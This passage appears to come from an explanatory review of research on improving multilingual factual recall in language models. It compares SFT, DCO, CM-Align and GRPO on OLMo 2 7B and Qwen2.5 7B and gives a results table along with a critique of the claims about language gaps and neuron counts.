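Translating every question costs time, so von Rad and colleagues tried to build better access into the model. PolyFact has 58,807 facts in 12 languages, written as multiple-choice questions. They used it to compare four kinds of training on OLMo 2 7B, which learned mostly from English text, and on the more multilingual Qwen2.5 7B:

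- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the right answer separately in each language
- DCO, which makes the model's probabilities for the answer options more alike across languages
- CM-Align, which uses the model's own English answers as a guide for other languages
- a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which scores the answers to a question in all 12 languages together and gives a bonus if every one is right

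The next table shows changes in points. Consistency measures how similarly the model ranks the answer options in different languages. Free recall is accuracy on KLAR, a separate set of questions without answer options, after removing any overlap with the training data. It covers seven languages used in training and ten that were not.

| Training | OLMo, consistency | OLMo, free recall (trained / new languages) | Qwen, consistency | Qwen, free recall (trained / new languages) |
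|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.3 | 24.6 / 13.3 | 62.4 | 47.7 / 35.8 |
| SFT | −0.6 | +1.3 / −0.3 | +3.3 | +2.8 / +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 / +4.0 | +5.9 | −0.6 / +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +11.8 / +8.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 / +3.2 |
| GRPO | −0.1 | +8.4 / +5.9 | +1.6 | +9.4 / +8.2 |

OLMo improved by 11.5 points in Dutch and 10.7 in Vietnamese, although its GRPO training included neither language. The training data didn't contain the test facts either, so the model must have gained access to facts it already had. Consistency and recall are different skills, because DCO gave Qwen the largest rise in consistency but did not improve its recall, while GRPO improved OLMo's recall considerably and left its consistency unchanged.

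It is less certain whether the training improved access between languages in particular. Von Rad and colleagues say that it narrowed the spread between OLMo's strong and weak languages. This is true in relative terms, since accuracy more than doubled in Arabic and Japanese and rose by only 17% in English. But English gained about 11 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 62.9%, while Japanese gained 8.7 and Chinese 5.4, so the gap between English and Chinese grew from 53 points to about 58. Learning to convert English facts into other languages can't improve accuracy in English, so part of the gain in every language probably came from learning to give short, direct answers.

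In both the "Londres" example and its Chinese counterpart, the answer in the prompt's language overtook the English one in the later layers after GRPO, which suggests that the training repaired some failures at the output.

The evidence from neurons is weaker. After GRPO, LAPE found 2,310 English-specific neurons in OLMo, up from 1,671, and fewer for Bengali and Swahili. von Rad and colleagues read this as a sign of less language specialisation and more shared processing, but stress that they only observed the neurons and didn't switch any off. LAPE always selects 1% of all neurons, so more for English must mean fewer for other languages, and the counts can't show whether specialisation as a whole went up or down.

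More translated text helped little, if at all. Before the other training, von Rad and colleagues trained some copies of the models on 235.5 million tokens of talks presented in several languages side by side. On its own, this lowered free recall by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen for the trained languages, and by 5.0 and 12.0 for the new ones. Ai and colleagues saw only limited gains in consistency from parallel sentences. Models did better if their training had mixed languages within a sentence or explicitly matched words with their translations. Both methods directly train a model to treat "Itävalta" and "Austria" as the same country, whereas it has to infer this from translated passages.
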